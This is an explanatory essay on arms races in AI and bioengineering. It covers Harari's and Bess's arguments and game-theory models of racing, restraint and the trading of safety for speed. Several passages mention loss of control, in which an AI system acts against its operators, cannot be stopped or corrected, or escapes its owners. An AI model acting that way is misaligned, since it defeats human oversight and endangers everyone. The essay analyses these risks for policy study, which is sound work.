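# Arms races in AI and bioengineering, and why one country cannot regulate them alone

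## The argument and its premises

In an arms race, rivals build up a capability mainly because the others are doing so, or because they fear that the others are. The usual example is the American and Soviet build-up of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Several writers now apply the term to artificial intelligence (AI) and to bioengineering, the deliberate redesign of living things, from microbes to human embryos. They also claim that a country that regulates these technologies only within its own borders falls behind its rivals and stays exposed to whatever they build.

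Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gave a short version of this argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2020 (Harari, 2020, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*). He named three threats to human survival: nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption. He said no nation can prevent nuclear war, stop ecological collapse, or regulate AI and bioengineering by itself. Almost every government, he predicted, will say that it is one of the good guys and does not want to develop killer robots (weapons that decide for themselves whom to attack) or engineer human babies. But it will also say that it cannot trust its rivals to hold back, "so we must do it first". If governments let such a race develop, he concluded, humanity will lose no matter who wins.

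In that speech, Harari said he had in mind "far more primitive AI" than robots that rebel against humans. He thought it could put millions out of work, let a foreign power run a country through its data, and let a dictator read his subjects' anger from a bracelet. He also feared that governments, companies and armies would use bioengineering to enhance people's intelligence and discipline while neglecting their compassion.

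### Harari's versions, 2018 to 2026

Harari had made the case at greater length two years earlier in *We need a post-liberal order now*, a 2018 essay for *The Economist* published around the time of his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. He wrote that it would not be enough for the European Union alone to forbid killer robots, or for America alone to ban the genetic engineering of babies. If one country takes the risky path, the rest must follow for fear of falling behind, and in an arms race "all regulations will collapse". He was slightly more cautious about the outcome in the essay than in the speech, writing that humanity will "likely" be the loser. The remedy he proposed in the essay was trust. If the Germans told the French that they had no secret killer-robot laboratory under the Bavarian Alps, the French would probably believe them, and Harari wants Americans and Chinese to reach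 the same point. At Davos he put more weight on rules, asking for a commitment to some global rules rather than a global government. He compared this to the football World Cup, where France and Croatia can compete because they have agreed how to play.

He repeated the argument in interviews. In *Will Smart Robots Fight Our Wars and Take Our Jobs?*, Worrall (2018) reported Harari's view that rising nationalism and new technology would together cause trouble, and that a race to build killer robots was likely. In *A.I. is as threatening as climate change and nuclear war*, Churm recorded a 2019 version with more on genetics. Harari said biotechnology could make a small elite superhuman, and the rich would then be a different species from the poor.

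Since then, the harm Harari fears from the race has changed to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. In his Davos session of January 2026, summarized in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he argued that AI is an agent that can learn and decide independently, and no longer merely a tool. At a London event in October 2026, excerpted in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said that humans decide whether nuclear energy makes cheap electricity or kills millions, whereas AI can make decisions by itself. He added that he knows of no case in which a less intelligent entity controlled a more intelligent one, and that chickens do not control humans. This comparison is limited, since chickens did not build humans.

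Harari still does not ask anyone to halt AI. He said in London that people should use the systems they have for medicine and transport, and should not race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. In arguments of this kind, restraint means choosing not to develop a technology, or developing it more slowly than one could. The restraint Harari calls for in 2026 applies only to superintelligence, so people would keep most of the benefits he lists.

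### Bess's four technologies

Michael Bess, also a historian, applied the same reasoning more widely in *Planet in Peril* (2022), to fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology (the construction of new or heavily altered organisms) and AI. Each brings large benefits but is hard to control. Engineers cannot guarantee that it will work as they intend, and governments struggle to manage the political, economic and military competition that brings it into use. Bess finds people in all four fields arguing that if we do not build it, someone else will, and then we will be at their mercy.

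Fossil fuels seem to fit the refrain least well. A country burns coal because it is cheap, and would probably keep burning it even if it knew that no rival was doing so. Its temptation is to free-ride, enjoying a benefit (here, a stable climate) that others pay for. Harari's speech also treats the cases differently. It includes ecological collapse in the sentence about what no nation can do alone, but the governments that say they "must do it first" are talking only about killer robots and engineered babies.

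Bess also expected synthetic biology and advanced AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons because they would be much easier to make and hide. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large industrial plants, they leave a radioactive trace, and only states have them. He expected work on the newer technologies to go on in many laboratories, some of them private. The timeline in his book is now dated. In 2022 he saw no existential danger from the AI of the day and expected serious trouble in three to five decades. In a 2026 video lecture, Harari expected AI to become smarter than humans within a few years, or ten at most, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *歷史學家哈拉瑞：明知風險卻無人放慢腳步 AI競賽已近瘋狂* (2026).

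Neither historian thinks the race is inevitable. Bess gives the example of the supersonic airliner. Engineers built one, but airlines found it too expensive to operate, and today's passenger jets fly no faster than those of the 1960s. This is good evidence that people do not build everything they can. It is weaker evidence about arms races, because the airlines gave up something unprofitable, whereas AI and bioengineering are hard to restrain because governments and companies expect large gains from them.

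### The argument in six steps

With the examples taken out, the reasoning looks like this:

1. The harm crosses borders.
2. Being first pays.
3. No side can trust its rivals, or see well enough what they are doing.
4. So each side races.
5. So all sides lose.
6. So only joint rules work.

Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims, and each could be true of one technology and false of another. Steps 4 to 6 are inferences, and each requires a small assumption beyond the steps before it.

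**The harm crosses borders.** In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who acts. Bess opens his book with an extreme case. Before the first atomic test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi offered his fellow physicists a bet on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and if so whether it would burn only New Mexico or the whole planet. Physicists on the project had done calculations on the possibility three years earlier and ruled it out. Still, the lives of nearly everyone on Earth depended on that work being right, and hardly any of them knew about it.

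An externality can lead a government to accept a risk that the world as a whole would refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology has a one in a hundred chance of killing a tenth of the people in every country. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is eight million deaths. A government that counts only its own 400 million people will put the toll at 400,000 and weigh that against its full gain from the technology.

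**Being first brings an advantage**, which can be military or commercial. Harari described a commercial case in an interview for Axios' *How AI, surveillance and biometrics could converge in a tech arms race*. In his example, some countries let employers use an AI that analyses a candidate's entire life, while others refuse because they find it dangerous and discriminatory. If the adopters' economies pull ahead, companies in the other countries will press their governments to act. Harari calls this a race to the bottom, and it can happen even if nobody wants a weapon.

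In the same interview, he said AI differs from nuclear weapons because everyone agrees about the downsides of launching a nuclear weapon, while countries and companies will believe that deploying AI first gives them an advantage. The comparison is somewhat uneven because it sets the firing of nuclear weapons against the ordinary use of AI. Governments have seen plenty of advantage in owning nuclear weapons, even though they hope never to fire them.

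**No side can trust or observe its rivals.** Harari's 2018 essay raises two different worries without separating them. His imaginary government asks how it can know that its rivals are not already engineering babies, which is a worry about what they are doing now. It also says that it does not trust its rivals to regulate autonomous weapons, which is a worry about what they will choose to do. Verification, the means by which one party to an agreement can tell whether another is keeping it, could resolve the first worry. It would do less for the second, because a rival that keeps its word this year may stop next year.

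According to Keio University's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), Harari asks people at OpenAI, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu, which all develop advanced AI, why they are in such a hurry. The companies compete largely over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some of the people he asks say that they would like to slow down but cannot, because their competitors would win and the most ruthless would rule the world. In Morning Calm (2025), Korean Air's magazine, he calls this a "paradox of trust" because the developers say they cannot trust human competitors, yet they hurry to build a superintelligent machine that they would then have to trust. This testimony is second-hand, and developers have an obvious interest in an answer that excuses speed, but it is what one would expect if Harari's argument were right.

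**So each side races.** Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has exact terms for this step. A payoff is a number that stands for how much a party values an outcome, with everything it cares about counted in. A best response is the choice that gives a party its highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing its own choice alone. In symbols, let u_A(x, y) and u_B(x, y) be the payoffs to countries A and B when A chooses x and B chooses y. The pair (x\*, y\*) is a Nash equilibrium if

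u_A(x\*, y\*) ≥ u_A(x, y\*) for every x that A could choose, and

u_B(x\*, y\*) ≥ u_B(x\*, y) for every y that B could choose.

A game can have more than one equilibrium. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road, for example, are in equilibrium if both keep left or if both keep right. An equilibrium can also be one that everybody dislikes. In a lecture covered by 聯合新聞網, Harari described such a case, in which all sides know that high speed is dangerous but none dares to slow down first, because a rival that kept accelerating would win. That makes racing the best response to a rival who races, and mutual racing a Nash equilibrium. Harari's description does not settle what a government would do if it were sure that its rival was holding back. The answer determines whether the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, or a game that is easier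 to escape.

The conclusion that all sides lose follows only if the shared harm outweighs whatever the winner gains. That is far from obvious for the harms in Harari's 2020 Davos speech. A country that leads in AI might do very well out of other people's data while its competitors go bankrupt. But loss of control threatens everyone, including the makers of the system they cannot stop. Harari's conclusion therefore has better support in his 2026 version, provided that the danger he now describes is real.

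**So only joint rules work.** Step 3 creates a problem for this conclusion. A government that cannot trust or observe its rivals cannot tell whether they are keeping a treaty, and the fear that started the race would wreck the agreement to end it. The argument therefore works only if people can change the distrust described in step 3. Harari thinks they can, and offers France and Germany as proof. But that trust took a long time to grow. Bess notes that some four decades passed between the ruined Western Europe of 1950 and the Maastricht Treaty, which bound its nations into a partial union, while Harari now expects AI to overtake humans within ten years. His confidence in a global agreement has also wavered. In March 2025 he told the audience at Keio University that the possibility of one had "evaporated" since the last American election, and in 2026 he said it was not yet too late, partly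 because voters had begun to ask candidates about AI.

Proposals for joint rules also differ widely. Harari rejects world government, while Bess wants a federal one by about 2150, with a stronger United Nations, weighted voting, and military and economic means of dealing with cheats. National governments would still handle most everyday business. Until then, he proposes treaties on new weapons and climate pacts among small groups of countries.

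### Three separate claims

In his Davos speech, Harari argues that no country can regulate AI and bioengineering alone, that the world needs global rules, and that it does not matter who wins the arms race. He treats these as a single claim, but one could be true while another is false.

Even if no state can regulate these technologies alone, the rules may not have to be global. Harari said in the same speech that China and the United States lead the AI race and that most countries are far behind. If so, an agreement between those two governments might cover most of the danger from frontier AI, at least until other countries catch up. A similar agreement would cover much less of the danger from synthetic biology if Bess is right about the number of laboratories.

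The need for global rules also does not depend on the claim that it doesn't matter who wins. A government can prefer a treaty to a race and still care a great deal about winning if there has to be a race. Harari himself gives it reasons to care. He told the Davos audience that Britain and Japan industrialized early and went on to conquer and exploit much of the world, and that the same could happen with AI, in which case the people of a future "data colony" would surely think it mattered who had won.

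Taken literally, the claim that it does not matter who wins undercuts the rest of the argument. If the outcome were equally bad for the winner and the loser, being first would bring no advantage, step 2 would fail, and no well-informed government would have a reason to race. The claim makes more sense as one about odds. Bess compares these technologies to a business deal that pays a million dollars if it succeeds and kills you and your family if it fails. He thinks many people would take the deal at a one in a trillion chance of failure, and most would refuse at one in twenty. A race to superintelligence may be a similar gamble, with a real prize and a real chance of ruin for whoever gets there first. "It does not matter who wins" would then mean that the chance of ruin is large enough to outweigh the prize. Nobody has measured that chance, and Harari told his London audience that no one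 knows what the consequences will be. A government that puts it at one in a million and a government that puts it at one in five would expect quite different results from the same race.

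## The payoffs behind "we must do it first"

Whether Harari's imaginary government would still race if its rivals held back depends on how it values four outcomes, which game theorists set out in a table. Countries A and B each choose restraint or racing without knowing the other's choice, and each cell shows A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | R, R | S, T |
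| A races | T, S | P, P |

By convention, R (reward) is each side's payoff when both hold back, and P (punishment) is each side's payoff when both race. T (temptation) is the payoff for racing while the other side holds back, and S (the sucker's payoff) is the payoff for holding back while the other side races. How a government ranks these four payoffs determines which game it is in.

| Game | Ranking | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
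|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race |
| Assurance game | R > T ≥ P > S | Hold back | Race |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race | Race |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each side's best choice whatever the other does, so mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium. The assurance game, or stag hunt, has two equilibria, joint restraint and mutual racing, and both sides prefer joint restraint. In a deadlock, both sides race, and each prefers this to joint restraint.

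All three games can end with both countries racing, so an observer cannot tell from the race alone which game they are in. But the remedies differ. In an assurance game, each side only has to convince the other that it will hold back. That does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country does best by racing even when it is sure its rival will hold back, so an agreement needs penalties that lower T. In a deadlock, there is nothing to negotiate.

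Building a weapon and using it can even be two different games. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, gives made-up payoffs for building nuclear weapons and for firing them. Building is a prisoner's dilemma in this example. It costs 1, and a country with the only bomb can take 2 from its rival. A country that builds alone therefore gains 1 and its rival loses 2, but if both build, each loses 1. Once both are armed and can retaliate, firing is an assurance game. Striking first costs 2, waiting to be hit costs 5, and if both strike, each loses 4. Neither country wants to start a war, but each would strike if it were sure that the other was about to.

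### The security dilemma

Trust can be low even when no one has bad intentions. No world government protects states from one another, so each state arms itself for protection. Its neighbours cannot be sure what the weapons are for, so they arm themselves too, which leaves the first state less safe than before. The political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950.

Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether attack has the advantage over defence. If taking a neighbour's territory is easier than holding one's own, a state that waits may lose everything to a rival with a small lead, so S is very low. If defence has the advantage, a state can afford to wait, and S is not much worse than R. The second is whether other states can tell weapons for attack from weapons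 for defence. If they can, a state that only wants safety can show this by buying fortifications, and a state that buys weapons for attack reveals its aggressive aims.

Jervis combined the two conditions into four cases. In the most dangerous, attack is stronger than defence and looks just like it. If defence is stronger but looks like attack, states still frighten one another but can usually tolerate a rival getting somewhat ahead. If attack is stronger but recognizable, peaceful states at least get a warning. In the safest case, defence is stronger and easy to tell apart from attack.

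AI may be close to the most dangerous case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists ways analysts think it could favour attackers. It might help states or terrorists invent biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear deterrence depends on. Analysts disagree, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

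Attack and defence also seem hard to tell apart. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and tests of what a model can do are imprecise. Even a leak-proof missile defence, one item on the list, would let a country attack others without fearing retaliation.

### A worked example

How bad a catastrophe is, and how likely, can move two countries from one game to another. The numbers that follow are an illustration, not an estimate. Supremacy is worth 1 to each country, parity 0.5 and subordination 0. A catastrophe such as loss of control is worth −C to both. If one country races, the risk of catastrophe is 15%, and if both race it is 25%. A lone racer that avoids catastrophe gains supremacy. If both race and avoid it, each has an even chance of supremacy, which is worth 0.5 on average. Joint restraint preserves parity and carries no risk. The four payoffs are then:

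R = 0.5

T = 0.85 × 1 − 0.15C = 0.85 − 0.15C

S = 0.85 × 0 − 0.15C = −0.15C

P = 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25C = 0.375 − 0.25C

If B holds back, A does better by racing when T > R, which means 0.85 − 0.15C > 0.5, or C below about 2.3. If B races, A does better by racing too when P > S, which means 0.375 > 0.10C, or C below 3.75.

| | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (race alone) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
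| R (both hold back) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P (both race) | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.875 |
| S (hold back alone) | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.75 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Restraint dominates |

So when C is below about 2.3, each country does best by racing whatever the other does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2.3 and 3.75 they are in an assurance game. Above 3.75 they are in what game theorists call harmony. Each does best by holding back even if the other races, because joining in would add ten percentage points of risk for an even chance at supremacy.

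In the assurance game a government has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. Call that probability q. Restraint pays if

q ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

At C = 3 this is 0.075 / 0.175, or about 43%. A government that thought its rival a little more likely to race than not could still sensibly hold back. But the figure is sensitive to C. At C = 2.5 the government would need to be 83% confident that its rival would hold back, and at C = 3.5 only 12.5%.

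Deadlock does not occur here when the two sides are equal, but it can occur for a side with a large lead. Suppose A is so far ahead that it would gain supremacy 80% of the time if both raced safely. Its payoff from mutual racing is 0.6 − 0.25C, which exceeds the payoff from parity whenever C is below 0.4. A leader that sees little danger would therefore have no interest in a treaty, however much the other side wanted one.

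The result for C above 3.75 depends on the assumption that a second racer makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose instead that the risk is 15% whether one country races or both do. Then P is 0.425 − 0.15C, which exceeds S by 0.425 however large C is. A country that expects its rival to race should always race too, because doing so gives it a chance of winning without adding to the danger. The game still becomes an assurance game at C = 2.3, but it never becomes harmony, and at C = 3 each country needs to be at least 81% sure that the other won't race before it holds back.

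*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, builds this second assumption into its model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In the model, exactly one of two countries develops AGI, and both suffer a shared loss c if either cuts corners to go faster. The loss is the same if both cut corners.

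Let D be the gap between the payoffs for coming first and second, and let x, which is less than 0.5, be the chance that a careful country beats a hasty one. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)D is greater than the shared cost of haste, c, and an assurance game if it is less than c. For example, if a careful country would beat a hasty one one time in five and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, the turning point is a shared cost of 3. Above that cost, joint caution is stable, but so is joint haste.

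It is unclear which assumption fits AI better. If the first uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, a second project that finishes later adds little danger of its own. But the second project may add risk before then, by frightening the first project's developers into spending less time on safety.

### If the game repeats

Countries usually deal with each other more than once, and this can rescue restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that both hold back until one of them races, after which both race for ever. Game theorists call this policy a grim trigger. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a payoff in the next round is worth now, as a fraction of the same payoff today. Permanent restraint is worth R / (1 − δ). A country that breaks the deal gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Keeping the deal pays if

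δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

At C = 1 in the worked example this is 0.20 / 0.575, or about 0.35. A government that valued next year's payoff at even half of this year's would therefore keep its word, although it would race if there were only a single round. Both sides must be able to see a breach, or nothing triggers the punishment. They must also not know which round is the last. Each would race in a known last round, so neither would have any future cooperation to protect in the round before it and both would race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

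The grim trigger relies on the victim being able to retaliate. If racing for a single round wins a prize that decides the contest for good, the loser has no later round in which to punish the winner. A catastrophe would also end the game. The grim trigger is therefore poorly suited to a race to superintelligence if the prize really is decisive, which a later section examines.

Abraham and colleagues deal with the problem by treating AGI as a one-time event that could arrive in any round and ends the game when it does. Until then both countries earn smaller returns from ordinary progress. Let p be the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and let g be how much more a country earns per round from joint caution than from rushing alone. If each country sticks to one policy throughout, joint caution is stable when

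(1 − p) × [(0.5 − x)D − c] < p × g.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the term in square brackets is 1 and g is 0.2. Joint caution is then stable only while the chance of AGI arriving in a round stays below about 17%. So the best time to make an agreement is while AGI still seems far off, which is presumably also when governments see the least need for one.

In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated games. He starts from a one-round game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation would bring the most growth, but each country's dominant choice is to sabotage the other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, and so does adding a "wonder weapon" or the option of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds existential and systemic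 risks that build up over time. His games differ from the RAND model just described, but in both, a shared danger makes the players more likely to show restraint.

### Four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a richer version of the two-country table to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interest. They published it in May 2026. Each country either pauses or races, and five quantities determine the payoffs:

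- Δ, the capability gap, is how far the leading country is ahead.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence to both countries, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
- σ, which they call technological uncertainty, sets how loosely a lead predicts victory.
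- s, the safety level, is the probability that the winner's system stays under control. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which gives the assumed 15% risk.

A country's expected payoff is

Pr(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + Pr(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C],

where s′ is the rival's safety level. Racing raises the chance of winning and lowers s. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which rivals trade safety for speed, did not let a catastrophe cost more than victory is worth. Roussel and colleagues do allow this, and most of their new results come from it.

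They find four "worlds". In Preemption both countries race, and the prisoner's dilemma is one case of this. Trust is the assurance game. In Safe Harmony both pause. The fourth, Subversion, requires one country to be ahead. The leader fears a catastrophe and can probably win without hurrying, so it pauses. The laggard sees this as its one chance to overtake, so it races. Reassuring the laggard is useless because it is not afraid of the leader racing. It would pause only if it came to fear the catastrophe more or want the prize less.

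Their formulas give the following boundaries between two equally capable countries:

| Setting | Both race if C is below | Either outcome is stable between | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |

A smaller prize and a less predictable winner both make pausing easier, while a gap between the countries makes pausing harder for the one behind. If W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader would win 90% of the time when both make the same choice, Subversion covers C from about 1.0 to 3.7. If the countries were equal, a mutual pause would already be stable at a C of 2 or 3.

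Some of the labels in this model are misleading. The paper presents σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas one country always wins, and a larger σ only weakens the link between being ahead and winning. A country that "pauses" can also still build superintelligence. When both countries pause, one of them wins and builds it with no risk, and a country that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18% of the time at σ = 0.1. The model's moratorium is therefore closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban, which makes it more attractive than a real ban might be.

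In the model, a second racer also adds little danger, because only the winner's safety level counts. With equal countries and σ = 0.1, the risk is about 12% if one races and 15% if both do. This helps explain why C must be almost 9 before a country will hold back alone, when 3.75 was enough in the worked example.

The 15% is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and on an earlier survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. They note that typical forecasts of extinction are nearer 5%. None of these figures measures s, the additional risk from a race compared with a pause.

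The paper has not been peer reviewed. It treats each country as a single decision-maker with only two choices, a full pause or a race. It proposes adding a third option, continuing with more safety work, but predicts that this would make sense only in a narrow range of cases. It also predicts that including more than two countries would shrink the range of conditions under which a pause is stable. Two of the co-authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The algebra is easy to check, but an interest in the outcome could have influenced the choice of assumptions, and the assumption that a pause is harmless favours pausing.

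### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by accepting the premises of those who want America to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. It argues that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the country in front.

Their first reason is the risk of war. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have grounds to attack the project's data centres before that happened. The project would probably be too large to keep secret. Successful spying would let the rival keep pace, erasing the lead, and if spying failed, the rival might turn to force.

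Loss of control is another danger. A system that could defeat every army would be just as deadly to its owners if it escaped. It would also have to improve extremely fast to gain such a lead, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is. They also warn that the winner's own citizens would be at risk. Whoever ran the system would have as large an advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over its rivals, and could more easily stage a coup, so a country that raced to protect democracy might lose its own.

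They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for the assurance game. Their sample payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival is only 11% likely to do the same. This fits their claim that inspections could be far from perfect. But they chose the numbers to illustrate the game and did not derive them from the dangers.

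Another example in the same paper leads to a very different conclusion. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States stops, and it regards Chinese dominance as being as bad as human extinction. It therefore races, because 10% is less than 20%. By that reasoning, it would stop only if it were at least 90% sure that China would not go ahead.

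The gap between 11% and 90% comes mainly from different assumptions about how bad it is to lose. In the worked example above, subordination was worth 0 and catastrophe −C. If a government considers them equally bad, S falls to −C, and at C = 3 the confidence it needs in its rival rises from 43% to 94%. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might reason this way. Some people said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War, and people with the same attitude in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. The game is still an assurance game, but hardly any real government would trust its rival enough to hold back.

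Katzke and Futerman write that the necessary confidence falls as the gap between joint restraint and mutual racing widens, which is true if S and T stay fixed. But a catastrophe also hits the country that held back, so S tends to fall along with P, and a more dangerous race does not necessarily make restraint safer.

They also expect rivals to be able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI, because it would need the very largest data centres, at least until better algorithms or training spread over many sites make smaller centres sufficient. This would help a government check whether its rival is racing, but it would not settle Jervis's question of whether the rival wants protection or dominance.

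Their argument works well against someone who accepts both premises, but much less well against a government that doubts superintelligence would be decisive and wants better AI only for income and ordinary military uses.

### Do governments think the cost is high enough?

The thresholds above describe what a government would do given its beliefs, and its belief about probability matters as much as its belief about severity. If r is the risk that a lone racer brings, and the payoffs are those of the worked example, joint restraint is stable once C exceeds 0.5/r − 1. This threshold is 2.3 at the 15% risk used earlier, 4 at 10%, 9 at 5%, and 49 at 1%.

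*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives the same condition in another form, using a world in which nobody builds superintelligence as the baseline. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to make restraint stable. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. These ratios do not seem excessive for anyone who takes extinction seriously, though one reader of the post objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might value victory almost as highly as survival.

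Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. That year, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden then ordered AI developers to share safety test results in October 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration on frontier AI at Bletchley Park the next month, and several governments set up AI safety institutes.

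These steps show concern, but they required little sacrifice, and no government gave up any AI capability. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues find that his administration seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. They think policymakers who have never seen such a system are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.

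The US government does not act as though it fully believes in the prize either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and now lets Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the balance of power would hardly do that. Perhaps it doubts both the danger and the decisive advantage, and values AI mostly as an industry. If so, Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states are well informed is false, and their reason for expecting restraint fails with it.

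Some company leaders come closer to holding the necessary beliefs. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and both continue to build frontier models. This is consistent with an assurance game in which no player trusts the others, and it matches what developers told Harari, but it is also consistent with simply wanting to win.

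Beijing's views are harder to judge. The same post notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, but that an outsider can hardly tell how much that means. Even if Beijing sincerely feared losing control, that alone would not prevent a race. Suppose that China's payoffs make an assurance game and America's make a prisoner's dilemma. America races whatever China does, and China's best response is to race as well, even though it would have held back if America had.

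## How competition reduces safety

In the worked example above, the assumed risk of catastrophe was 15% with one country racing and 25% with two. In a real race, the risk depends partly on how careful the competitors choose to be. Testing a system before switching it on takes time and staff that could be used to finish sooner, so each competitor has to decide how much speed to give up for safety.

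### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this decision for teams that race to build the first powerful AI. The model works like this:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
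- The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first.
- With probability s the winner's AI works as intended. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

The variable e measures enmity between teams, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The variable μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by skipping all precautions while the other takes them all. If μ is 10, skipping precautions seldom changes who wins.

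Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then face the same decision. In a symmetric equilibrium, they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought this assumption was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organizations knew their staff and funding but not how hard the problem was.

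To find s, let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. This makes a difference if the team would otherwise have trailed its best rival by less than ε, which happens with probability ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is seε/μ. The cost is a slightly more dangerous AI in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. In equilibrium the two must be equal:

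se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s, which is 50% for two teams and 80% for five when μ = 1 and e = 1. With five teams, each would win only one race in five without cutting corners, so it has less to lose by cutting them. Halving the enmity between two teams to e = 0.5 reduces the risk to zero.

These risks are high partly because the model never lets a disaster be worse than a rival's victory at full enmity. Adding the catastrophe cost C from the worked example changes this a good deal. If a disaster is worth −C to every team, carelessness costs ε(1 + C)/n, and the equilibrium becomes

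s = μ(1 + C)/(en)

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams now choose complete safety once C reaches 1, and five teams do so once C reaches 4. So the more teams there are, the more they must fear the disaster before they choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and steering research towards methods that give teams little advantage for cutting corners. They are not hopeful about the last, because the size of that advantage depends largely on the technology itself.

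### What the teams know

Now let each team learn its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Its equilibrium safety level is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. A weak team knows that it will probably lose if it is careful, so it gives up little by being careless. A strong team has more to protect. But even the strongest possible team, with x = μ, is no safer than it would have been without the knowledge, because en − e + 1 is never smaller than en. So learning about themselves makes the weaker teams more reckless without making the strong ones any more careful.

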